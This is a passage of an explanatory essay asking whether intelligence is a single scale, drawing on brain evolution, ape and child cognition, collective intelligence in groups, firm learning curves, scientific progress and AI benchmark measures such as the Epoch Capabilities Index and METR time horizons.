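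Brain size seems to follow a driven trend in some groups but not in others. Chris Venditti and colleagues (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, found that brains tended to grow relative to bodies in primates, rodents and carnivores, but not in mammals as a whole. The evidence for a drive is strongest among hominins (humans and our extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees). *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* used data from living and fossil species and found a directional trend toward larger hominin brains that accelerated over time. Thomas Püschel and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found that this growth happened gradually within species, not in jumps when new species appeared.

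Brains have also shrunk in some lineages. The talapoin, a dwarf African monkey, evolved a smaller brain than its ancestors had, and one population of Bornean orangutans has smaller brains than other orangutans, possibly because food is scarce. *Homo floresiensis*, a hominin that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until roughly 50,000 years ago, had a brain about a third the size of ours. Some researchers think it descended from the larger-brained *Homo erectus*, in which case its lineage lost much of its brain size. Archaeologists have nevertheless found stone tools alongside its bones.

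Those tools are a reminder that a skull shows how large a brain was, but not what its owner could do. We can still reasonably conclude that our lineage became more intelligent, because hominin brains grew while hominin tools became more complex. The claim that species in general become more intelligent is much too general, since many lineages show no such trend and some may have become less intelligent.

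### Humans and chimpanzees

People who doubt that intelligence is a single scale often accept that humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees. Defenders of the comparative definition can fairly ask why we should need a theory of intelligence to compare machines if we don't need one to compare these species.

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) suggests that humans don't just have more of a single ability than other apes. Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On physical tasks, which involved space, quantities and causes, the children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% right. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about 74% right and the chimpanzees about 36%.

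Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) quotes an explanation from the journal *Science* that the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees, which makes the tie on physical tasks less surprising. The informative result is the large difference on social tasks. If one number determined performance on both kinds of task, children who matched chimpanzees on physical tasks should also have matched them on social tasks.

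Critics including the primatologist Frans de Waal objected that the social tasks were unfair because humans ran them, so only the children were dealing with their own species. This might explain part of the gap on those tasks. The study also didn't compare chimpanzees with human adults, who would presumably do better than them on both kinds of task.

The most famous case of a chimpanzee outperforming adult humans at a mental task doesn't show that chimpanzees have better memories than we do, because the chimpanzee, Ayumu, had practised far more than the people. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa briefly showed five numerals on a touchscreen, covered them with white squares and rewarded Ayumu for touching the squares in numerical order. When the numerals were visible for only about a fifth of a second, Ayumu was right about 80% of the time and university students about 40%. But two people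 matched Ayumu's accuracy after Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave them extensive practice in 2009, and Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reached a similar conclusion in 2010. A difference in training can easily be mistaken for a difference between species.

If humans are at least as good as another species at nearly everything, we can rank the two without weighing one ability against another, but that doesn't help us rank chimpanzees against ravens.

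It is also unclear how much of the gap is due to individual intelligence. A present-day adult can draw on language, written numbers and thousands of years of other people's discoveries. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* argues that people of fairly modest intelligence, by inventing and selecting ideas over many generations, can produce far more sophisticated solutions than any single genius could. One of its examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People make it edible by soaking and toasting it at length. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over time, so a clever cook who stopped once the bitterness was gone could end up worse off than one who followed tradition.

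Claidière, Smith and colleagues (2014) note in *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* that other animals have culture too, but often in a limited form that does not build up over generations. In their experiment, baboons reproduced patterns on a touchscreen, and each baboon's responses became the patterns for the next one to copy. Systematic structure emerged along the chain, so at least some of what culture needs to accumulate is not unique to humans.

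We can't divide the gap between a modern engineer and a chimpanzee into a percentage for brains and a percentage for culture, any more than we can say how much of a field's area is due to its length. Chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn to read or do algebra, so access to our culture is not enough without a brain that can absorb it. But people who lived 50,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours and couldn't read or do algebra either. Whole communities took many generations to make these and many of a modern engineer's other abilities possible.

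## Do firms and scientific fields become more intelligent?

If whole communities made many of a modern engineer's abilities possible, perhaps those communities became more intelligent. The argument for the comparative definition relies on two kinds of community, firms and scientific fields. Neither can take an IQ test, but a small group of people can by working out the answers together.

### Do groups have a general factor?

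In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues gave groups varied tests like those psychologists give individuals. In their first study, 40 groups of three people spent up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. A single factor, which the researchers called *c* for collective intelligence, accounted for 43% of the variance, and the next factor for only 18%. Groups with a higher *c* also did better when they later played checkers against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52.

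A second study, of 152 groups, produced a similar factor. Across both studies, *c* correlated surprisingly weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). It correlated more strongly with how well members could read emotions from photographs of people's eyes (0.26), and it was lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking.

The 43% is less impressive than it looks, because the leading factor of five tests would account for 20% of the variance even if the tests were uncorrelated, and when Shalizi randomly generated positive correlations between five tests, it accounted for 47% on average. The share of variance that *c* accounted for also differed widely between tasks. Squaring each task's correlation with *c* gives 74% for pattern puzzles and 64% for a group typing task, but only 18% for moral reasoning and 14% for brainstorming.

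Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, made a similar complaint after reanalysing six samples. They found that the general factor explained little of the variance on many tasks, and they suspected that even the modest correlations between tasks were inflated. For example, some groups may not have tried hard, which would lower their scores on every task. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that Crede and Howardson had misinterpreted the evidence about the tasks, and that neither the effort nor the abilities of individual members explained the correlations.

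Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta questioned whether *c* is anything more than the members' intelligence. In three studies with 312 people, they found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. The correlation of 0.15 that Woolley and colleagues reported corresponds to about 2% of the differences. Small samples may explain part of this disagreement, since Bates and Gupta's studies each had 26 to 40 groups. With 40 groups, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 0.56.

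Combining the studies has not settled whether groups have a general intelligence factor, *c*. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for one. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the researchers work, how well a group collaborated was about twice as important for predicting *c* as its members' skill. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that the pooled studies were all the researchers' own. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, had already found that in the wider literature, every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed.

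The number of factors is also in doubt. In the 2024 study of 29 student groups, two factors fitted the results better than one. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) themselves now favour a hierarchy with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning. Their paper, *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, draws on 22 studies with the same number of groups as the earlier analysis.

Some groups probably are better than others across a range of tasks, but it is unclear how wide that range is or how much of the advantage comes from having clever members. Even if *c* were well established, it would, like IQ, describe how groups differ from each other and not how any of them changes. Woolley and colleagues suggest that it should be easier to raise the intelligence of a group than of a person, perhaps with better tools for collaboration. A group can also replace its members. Firms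 often keep records for decades, so we can use them to study whether organisations do improve.

### Firms that learn and forget

In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that aircraft took less labour and material to build as the total number built went up. His estimates led engineers to adopt the "20% learning curve", on which the inputs for each plane fall by 20% every time cumulative production doubles. If the first plane takes 100,000 hours of labour, the curve looks like this:

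| Plane | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 8th | 16th | 32nd | 64th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 100,000 | 80,000 | 64,000 | 51,200 | 40,960 | 32,768 | 26,214 |

The *n*th plane takes 100,000 × *n*^(−0.322) hours, because 2^(−0.322) is 0.8. A factory that builds planes at a steady rate therefore improves more and more slowly. The ninth plane is the first to take less than half the original time, and the 75th is the first to take less than a quarter.

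Firms can also get worse. In *Learning and Forgetting*, the economist Lanier Benkard studied the labour Lockheed used to build each of its 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984. By the 112th plane, the hours had fallen to about one-sixth of those for the first. They then rose again and were still rising when Lockheed increased production in the late 1970s.

Benkard attributes this to the firm forgetting. In the model that fitted best, each plane adds to the firm's stock of experience, but the stock shrinks by 4% a month, so only 61% of it survives a year. A firm that builds at a constant rate therefore stops improving when its stock equals 25 months of output, because it then loses as much experience each month as it gains. At two planes a month, the firm can never have more than 50 planes' worth of experience, even if it has built hundreds. If it halves its production rate, its experience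 will eventually halve too. Benkard estimates that doubling the stock of experience cuts labour per plane by 35–40%, so halving it would raise labour per plane by 54–67%.

A firm can lose what it has learned even if none of its employees forget anything. Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, and when the firm laid people off, it often could not rehire them. Its contract with the machinists' union also gave senior workers the right to move into better jobs, so filling one vacancy could put as many as ten people into unfamiliar roles. The firm's experience was also partly specific to the model it was building, and only about 70% of it carried over when Lockheed introduced a version of the L-1011 with a shorter fuselage.

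Other economists think Benkard overestimated forgetting. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes a study by Morris Kleiner and two economists who had worked for Lockheed's rival McDonnell Douglas. Strikes, parts shortages and the need to repair grounded aircraft explained a similar rise in costs at McDonnell Douglas without organisational forgetting. When they applied their model to Lockheed, forgetting mattered much less than Benkard had thought. Benkard had tested whether a 1977 strike could explain the rise in Lockheed's costs and found that it could not. Kleiner's team had no direct data on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a proxy, so the size of the effect is still uncertain.

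Lockheed's workers got faster at particular jobs through repetition, so whichever side is right, it would be strange to say that the firm became more intelligent up to the 112th plane and less intelligent afterwards. Chollet's account of intelligence does not count skill gained through more practice, so a firm moving along a 20% learning curve is no more intelligent at the 64th plane than at the first. On this account, it would become more intelligent if the curve got steeper, so that each doubling of cumulative output cut labour per plane by, say, 30% instead of 20%.

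Some industrial learning, however, is closer to solving problems than to repetition. Benkard points out that engineers in a semiconductor or chemical plant study the plant's output and keep adjusting the process. A firm can get better at this kind of problem solving.

### What Indian textile firms learned from consultants

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) tested whether better management makes firms more productive. The researchers worked with 17 large textile firms near Mumbai, which had 28 plants in total, and randomly chose 11 of the firms to receive extensive free advice. Consultants spent a month assessing the plants of all 17 firms, then four months helping the chosen 11 adopt 38 standard practices, such as keeping the factory floor tidy, recording defects by type and servicing machines before they broke down.

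Within a year, productivity in the plants that received the extra help rose by about 17%. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, adds that quality defects fell by about half. The main reason the firms had not adopted the practices earlier was a lack of information. They had never heard of some, and apparently did not believe others would be profitable.

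Giving a student the answers to an exam raises the student's score, but we do not say that it makes the student more intelligent. Much of the improvement in Mumbai looks like this. But some of the practices were more like methods of study. Staff who record every defect and review the records each day can trace problems that the consultants never saw, and fix them without further help.

When the researchers returned eight or nine years later, they found some signs of this wider kind of improvement, as one of them, David McKenzie, describes in the World Bank's *The Toyota way or Entropy?*. The firms that had received the full programme had copied many of the practices to their other plants. They were also more likely to have hired consultants on their own, and had improved their marketing, which the original programme did not cover. The firms may have become better at improving themselves,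 or their owners may simply have learned that consultants were worth the money.

These firms had also lost about 40% of their original gain in management practices. The most common reason for dropping a practice was the arrival of a new plant manager. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020), the published paper on the return visit, also cites directors' lack of time and concludes that key employees matter a great deal. So particular people held at least some of what the firms had learned, and the firms lost it when those people left.

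Productivity alone doesn't show whether a firm has become more intelligent. A mill that buys faster looms will produce more per worker even if the same managers keep making the same decisions. A better test would be to give a firm a problem its manuals don't cover and see whether it does better than it would have done ten years earlier with the same equipment. That would separate the firm's ability to solve problems from its machinery and existing routines. Neither the Indian experiment nor Lockheed's production records were designed to do this.

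### Are firms already superintelligent?

Robin Hanson counts firms as superintelligences but thinks they improve only slowly, and his view of innovation helps explain why. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he says that most innovation consists of many small steps, and that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. If so, a firm can be far more capable than any person because it has accumulated so many tools, but it must still add new ones a few at a time.

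Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued with Hanson in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), objects that adding people to a group does not give it abilities that none of its members has, so a thousand ordinary physicists would not together have Einstein's ability.

Adding people to a vote can make a group more or less accurate, depending on how accurate its members are. Suppose three people independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 70% chance of being right. The majority will be right 78.4% of the time, more often than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as more people join. But if each person has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more people makes things worse. Voting can strengthen an ability that most members already have to some degree, but it can't supply one they lack. It also helps much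 less if everyone tends to make the same mistakes.

In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote after hearing suggestions from several strong young players. The crowd played far better than most of its members could have alone, but Kasparov won.

Yudkowsky's objection is less convincing, though, when people divide up the work, as they do in firms, instead of voting. Lockheed could build an L-1011, although no single person there could have built one or even known how to make all of its parts. The objection is stronger for tasks that people cannot divide. If a proof depends on an idea that nobody in the firm could come up with or recognise, hiring another thousand people of the same ability may not help.

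Nick Bostrom distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence, as AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* explains. Firms come closest to the collective kind, although Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any existing human group. Hanson can therefore be right that firms outperform individuals at many things, and Yudkowsky can also be right that firms do not think better thoughts. Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to beat tens of thousands of coordinated experts, so by their standard even a very large firm is closer to the group an ASI must beat than to an ASI.

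The essay *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues that organisations are intelligent because economists can model them as having preferences, and because they are powerful optimisers. It reports that the AI safety researcher Luke Muehlhauser disagreed, arguing that organisations are less versatile than human beings. This seems wrong for a big company, which can employ lawyers, chemists and cooks and set them all to work on the same day. But its employees have to communicate by talking and typing, so a decision that takes one person a minute may take a committee a week. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* adds that we can't easily separate a person into mental modules, which limits how anyone can redesign a group. A firm is therefore better than a person at some tasks and worse at others.

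Firms also raise the question of whether growing larger is enough to make them more intelligent, which rarely comes up with people. If two identical firms merge and carry on as before, the new firm will produce twice as much as either of the old ones, but it may not be more intelligent. When we pour two identical buckets of water into a tub, the mass doubles but the temperature stays the same, even though both are scalars. If a firm's intelligence is like mass, it can increase just by hiring, but if it is like temperature, the firm has to make better use of the people it already has.

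The same ambiguity affects attempts to measure whole societies. *SRG 4*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, lists changes that may have made human organisations "smarter", including writing, printing, currency and better governance, and asks whether GDP would be a reasonable measure of progress. A country's GDP can double because its people have found better ways to work together, or because there are twice as many of them. Dividing by population would correct for population growth, but a country that discovered oil would still seem to have suddenly become more intelligent.

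### What can a scientific field get better at?

When people say that a scientific field has advanced, they might mean that it has recorded more knowledge, that it makes discoveries faster, or that its members understand their subject better. These need not increase together. A field could have more recorded knowledge than ever while its researchers added to it more slowly and understood less of it.

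#### Stored knowledge and closeness to the truth

Counting published results is a poor way to measure a field's knowledge, because some of them are wrong. We might instead ask whether the field's theories have come closer to the truth. In the 1960s the philosopher Karl Popper proposed a definition of this that resembles dominance. One theory is closer to the truth than another if it keeps all the other's true consequences, adds no false ones, and either has an extra true consequence or lacks one of the other's false ones.

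In 1974 the philosophers David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently showed that Popper's definition can never rank one false theory above another. Suppose a theory implies a falsehood, F, and we improve it by adding a truth, T, that it did not imply before. The new theory also implies "F and T", a falsehood that the old theory did not imply. So adding a truth to a false theory always adds a falsehood too. Similarly, a theory that is still false cannot lose a falsehood without losing a truth. Since most past scientific theories were false in some respect, the definition cannot rank them.

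Miller objected to the alternative of counting mistakes because the count depends on the language we use. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecaster who predicts that it will be cold, rainy and windy has made one mistake, and one who predicts that it will be cold, dry and still has made three.

Now suppose we describe the weather with two new words. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still.

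| | In ordinary words | Mistakes | In the new words | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weather | Hot, rainy, windy | | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | |
| First forecast | Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Second forecast | Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The forecasts have not changed, but in the new words the second is closer to the truth. We can't dismiss the new words for having complicated definitions, because someone who grew up with those words would need an equally complicated definition of "rainy", as weather that is either hot and Minnesotan or cold and not Minnesotan.

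For the weather, one can plausibly reply that rain is a real feature of the world and being Minnesotan is not. This reply helps less in comparing the physics of different centuries, because physicists of different centuries also disagree about which features of the world are real. Choosing a reference machine for universal intelligence raises a similar problem, since a different language for describing environments could reverse the ranking of two agents.

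Both problems disappear if a field only ever adds truths. Popper's definition ranks one true theory above another if it implies everything the other does and more, and changing the language doesn't change what a theory implies. Mathematics probably comes closest to this ideal, since a correct proof stays correct.

#### The rate of discovery

Perhaps a field becomes more intelligent when its researchers make discoveries faster. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity in various industries by dividing the rate of progress by the number of researchers. In their best-known example, the number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers. They found that research productivity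 has also fallen in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

This result depends on treating every doubling as the same amount of progress. Doubling from 1,000 transistors adds 1,000, while doubling from 1 billion adds 1 billion. If we count transistors instead of doublings, each researcher adds about 56,000 times as many in the later step, even though it takes 18 times as many researchers. Economists have good reasons to care about percentage growth, but those reasons concern the economy, not how clever the researchers are.

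Even if output per researcher has fallen, that does not mean chip designers have become less intelligent, because the problems have probably become harder. In the Rasch model, a field that starts with a 50% chance of solving a typical problem has a 27% chance after its ability rises by one unit and the difficulty rises by two. To tell whether a field's ability has changed, we would have to give today's researchers the problems of 1970 without letting them look up the answers.

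### Mathematics and computer science in 2026

In the past, a mathematician who had proved a theorem could usually explain why it was true, so the field's understanding could be expected to grow as mathematicians proved more theorems. But AI systems can now prove major theorems before any person understands the proof.

Twenty-five Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, protested in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026) that AI companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI can solve such problems, but argued that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A proxy can work well for centuries and then fail when someone finds a way to achieve it without achieving the real goal.

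The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The two previous conferences each received about 800 submissions, but the public list for 2027 had 1,665 by November 2026. The new rules limit each person to five papers and require a video of an author explaining each one. Authors may use AI, so the ideas need not come from people. The video lets the committee check whether at least one person understands the result, which it can no longer infer from a correct proof.

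Theoretical computer science has become more capable, judging by its discoveries. Whether it has become more intelligent depends partly on what we count as the field. The essay on organisations that quotes Muehlhauser treats an organisation's information technology as part of the organisation. If we likewise count AI systems as part of the field, it can now solve problems that were beyond it two years ago. If the field is just its researchers, they have gained powerful tools, which doesn't necessarily make them more intelligent.

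Researchers can also come to understand a proof after a machine has found it. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems involving numbers and networks. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened. A solution can be a good starting point for understanding, though Tao and the other medallists are right that the two are not the same.

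The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same month is a harder test for the idea that a field's knowledge simply accumulates. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no choices involved. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be met at once, when each can be met in up to three ways. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic published a separate refutation by an internal Claude model. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

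Many earlier results had the form "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, then this other problem has no fast algorithm". Those theorems are still correct, so the field has as many proofs as before. But because the hypothesis turned out to be false, they no longer imply anything about whether the other problems are hard. Some may be hard for different reasons, while others may have fast algorithms that few people looked for because they trusted the hypothesis. Computer scientists learned something important about 3-SAT, and as a result had less reason to believe many other things they thought they knew.

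## Do AI programs become more intelligent on one scale?

The AI systems that produced these proofs are much easier to test than the fields that use them. A researcher can give hundreds of models the same questions, repeat the test many times and start every attempt with the model in the same state. So AI programs ought to give clearer evidence of a single scale than the other four kinds of example in the argument for the comparative definition.

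### How many test scores become one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, such as mathematics problems or software bugs, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. A single benchmark can only distinguish between models within a limited range of ability. GPT-2 is much more capable than its predecessor, GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Nearly all strong recent models would score close to 100% on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading.

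Researchers combine benchmarks to cover a wider range. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then look for a few numbers that would reproduce those scores. If the table is nearly full, they can use factor analysis, as psychologists do with people's test scores.

Early studies reached different conclusions about how many numbers are needed to describe a language model's abilities. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, along with a narrower factor for knowledge and reading. Also in 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that one component accounted for about 80% of the variation in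 standard benchmark scores, far more than the general factor, g, accounts for in people's test scores.

Most models have taken only a few of the available benchmarks, though, so a large table has many gaps. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by estimating ability and difficulty together, much as item response models do for people and exam questions. Their formula is:

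score = σ(α × (C − D))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability.
- σ is an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and we set the difficulty of the easier one at 0. Model Q has scores on both, P only on the easier one, and R only on the harder one.

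| Model | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | Not taken (predicted: 12%) | 0 |
| Q | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| R | Not taken (predicted: 95%) | 73% | 3 |

Q's score of 88% on the easier benchmark puts its capability at 2. Q scored 50% on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must also be 2. R scored enough above 50% on the harder benchmark to put its capability one unit higher, at 3. R is therefore three units above P, although they have no test in common. Researchers call this "stitching" benchmarks together.

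Ho and colleagues did the same with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of a full table, and fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The scores alone don't determine the zero point or the size of a unit, so they set WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. This doesn't make GPT-5 66% more capable, because moving the zero point would change the percentage.

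The research institute Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These are some of its scores:

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
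| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |

The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best models without this feature gained 6 points a year. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top two places.

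The index leaves little doubt that Claude Fable 5 is more capable than GPT-4. We can't tell from it whether Fable 5 is more capable than Claude Opus 5, because their intervals almost coincide. Not every new program improves on older ones. GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, scored 143.6, well below GPT-5. The claim that AI programs become more intelligent is therefore about the best programs available at each date.

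Epoch AI's list contains no people, so although its scores look like IQs, we can't use them to find the score at which a model becomes more intelligent than humans. Adding people would be difficult because each benchmark's difficulty is an estimate of how hard it is for AI models, and people may find different benchmarks hard.

### What does a strong first factor prove?

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully capture a model's capabilities. They chose the simplest formula to see whether it would work, and it mostly did. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. But the errors had a pattern. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the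 reverse.

In November 2025, Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch, found a similar pattern in a table of benchmark scores. The most important dimension was general capability. The second separated models that were good at long tasks with software tools, but relatively weak at vision and mathematics, from models with the opposite strengths. Burnham called this second dimension "Claudiness" because Claude models were so prominent at one end.

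One reason general capability comes first is that the samples contain models of very different sizes. Suppose a model's scores for coding and for vision each equal its size plus an unrelated quirk with a variance of 1. If size has a variance of 4, the correlation between coding and vision is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. In a sample of models with similar sizes, where the variance of size is only 0.25, the correlation is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. So the same two abilities produce a strong general factor in one sample and a weak one in the other. Similarly, vocabulary and running speed would correlate strongly in a group that included both toddlers and adults.

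A model's size might matter less if developers didn't change other things along with it. A company that builds a larger model usually also trains it on more text, computer code and mathematics. It also knows which benchmarks its customers and rivals will look at. Burnham asked whether the general dimension exists because skills carry over from one task to another or because developers are trying to improve on all the benchmarks at once, either of which would produce the same table of scores.

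One could separate them by training a model on only one kind of task and seeing what else improved. The history of AI is a rough substitute for that experiment, because developers have pushed harder in some areas than in others. They have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers and works best when a computer can check them. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that does not let models use external tools. Recent training has not focused on that format. WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. But if better training in mathematics improved every ability equally, we would expect progress to be more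 even.

A general factor can still be useful. Genewein and colleagues call benchmark stitching a "sound framework" for extrapolating capabilities, and it probably is, so long as developers keep building models in much the same way. But the factor describes only the models that companies have chosen to build. Including AlphaGo, which could only play Go, would have weakened the correlations, and a company could build another system that excels at one task and can do nothing else. Ilić and Gignac left open whether their general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning skills acquired by training on a great deal of material. Much of the rise in benchmark scores would not count as an increase in intelligence on Chollet's account, which discounts skill that comes from more practice.

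### Measuring ability in hours of human work

An index score of 150 has no obvious meaning outside the index. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that anyone can understand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The typical time of those who succeed becomes the task's length. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses other figures, such as experts' estimates.
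2. An AI model attempts each task, usually six times.
3. Researchers fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. They find the length at which the predicted chance is 50%, which is the model's "time horizon".

In the original version of the method, the log-odds of success equal a − b × log₂(t), where t is the task's length in minutes, a depends on the model's ability, and b is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. If a is 6 and b is 1, the horizon is 64 minutes, where the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is 50%. The chance is 73% on a 32-minute task and 27% on a 128-minute task.

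A time horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people who set the times were new to each task and lacked the background knowledge that employees build up, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold each year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 they reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. METR needed the new tasks because its old ones had become too easy to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably.

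#### One horizon or several?

Two models may not have a definite order even on a single set of tasks. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. Suppose one model has the curve above with a = 6 and b = 1, and another has a = 11 and b = 2.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| a = 6, b = 1 | 64 minutes | 24 minutes |
| a = 11, b = 2 | 45 minutes | 28 minutes |

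The first model is ahead if we care about what a model can do half the time, and the second is ahead if we care more about reliability. The disagreement disappears if we assume that b is the same for every model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a method with this assumption predicts held-out results better than METR's original method on nearly every measure they tried. So in METR's data, the order of models probably doesn't depend much on which success rate we choose.

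The length of a task is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an AI. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If only length mattered, its chance of success would have been close to 50% on each task. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 AI models and 228 tasks. When a model attempted a task several times, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if only length and the model's ability mattered.

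Horizons vary much more between subjects. METR found that horizons in several other domains grew at similar exponential rates but started from very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model might manage a day's work in one field and a few minutes' work in another. The 27-hour horizon applies to programming and similar tasks with checkable answers.

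The exact numbers are uncertain even for those tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its analysis had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the speed of growth is much better established than the horizon of any one model.

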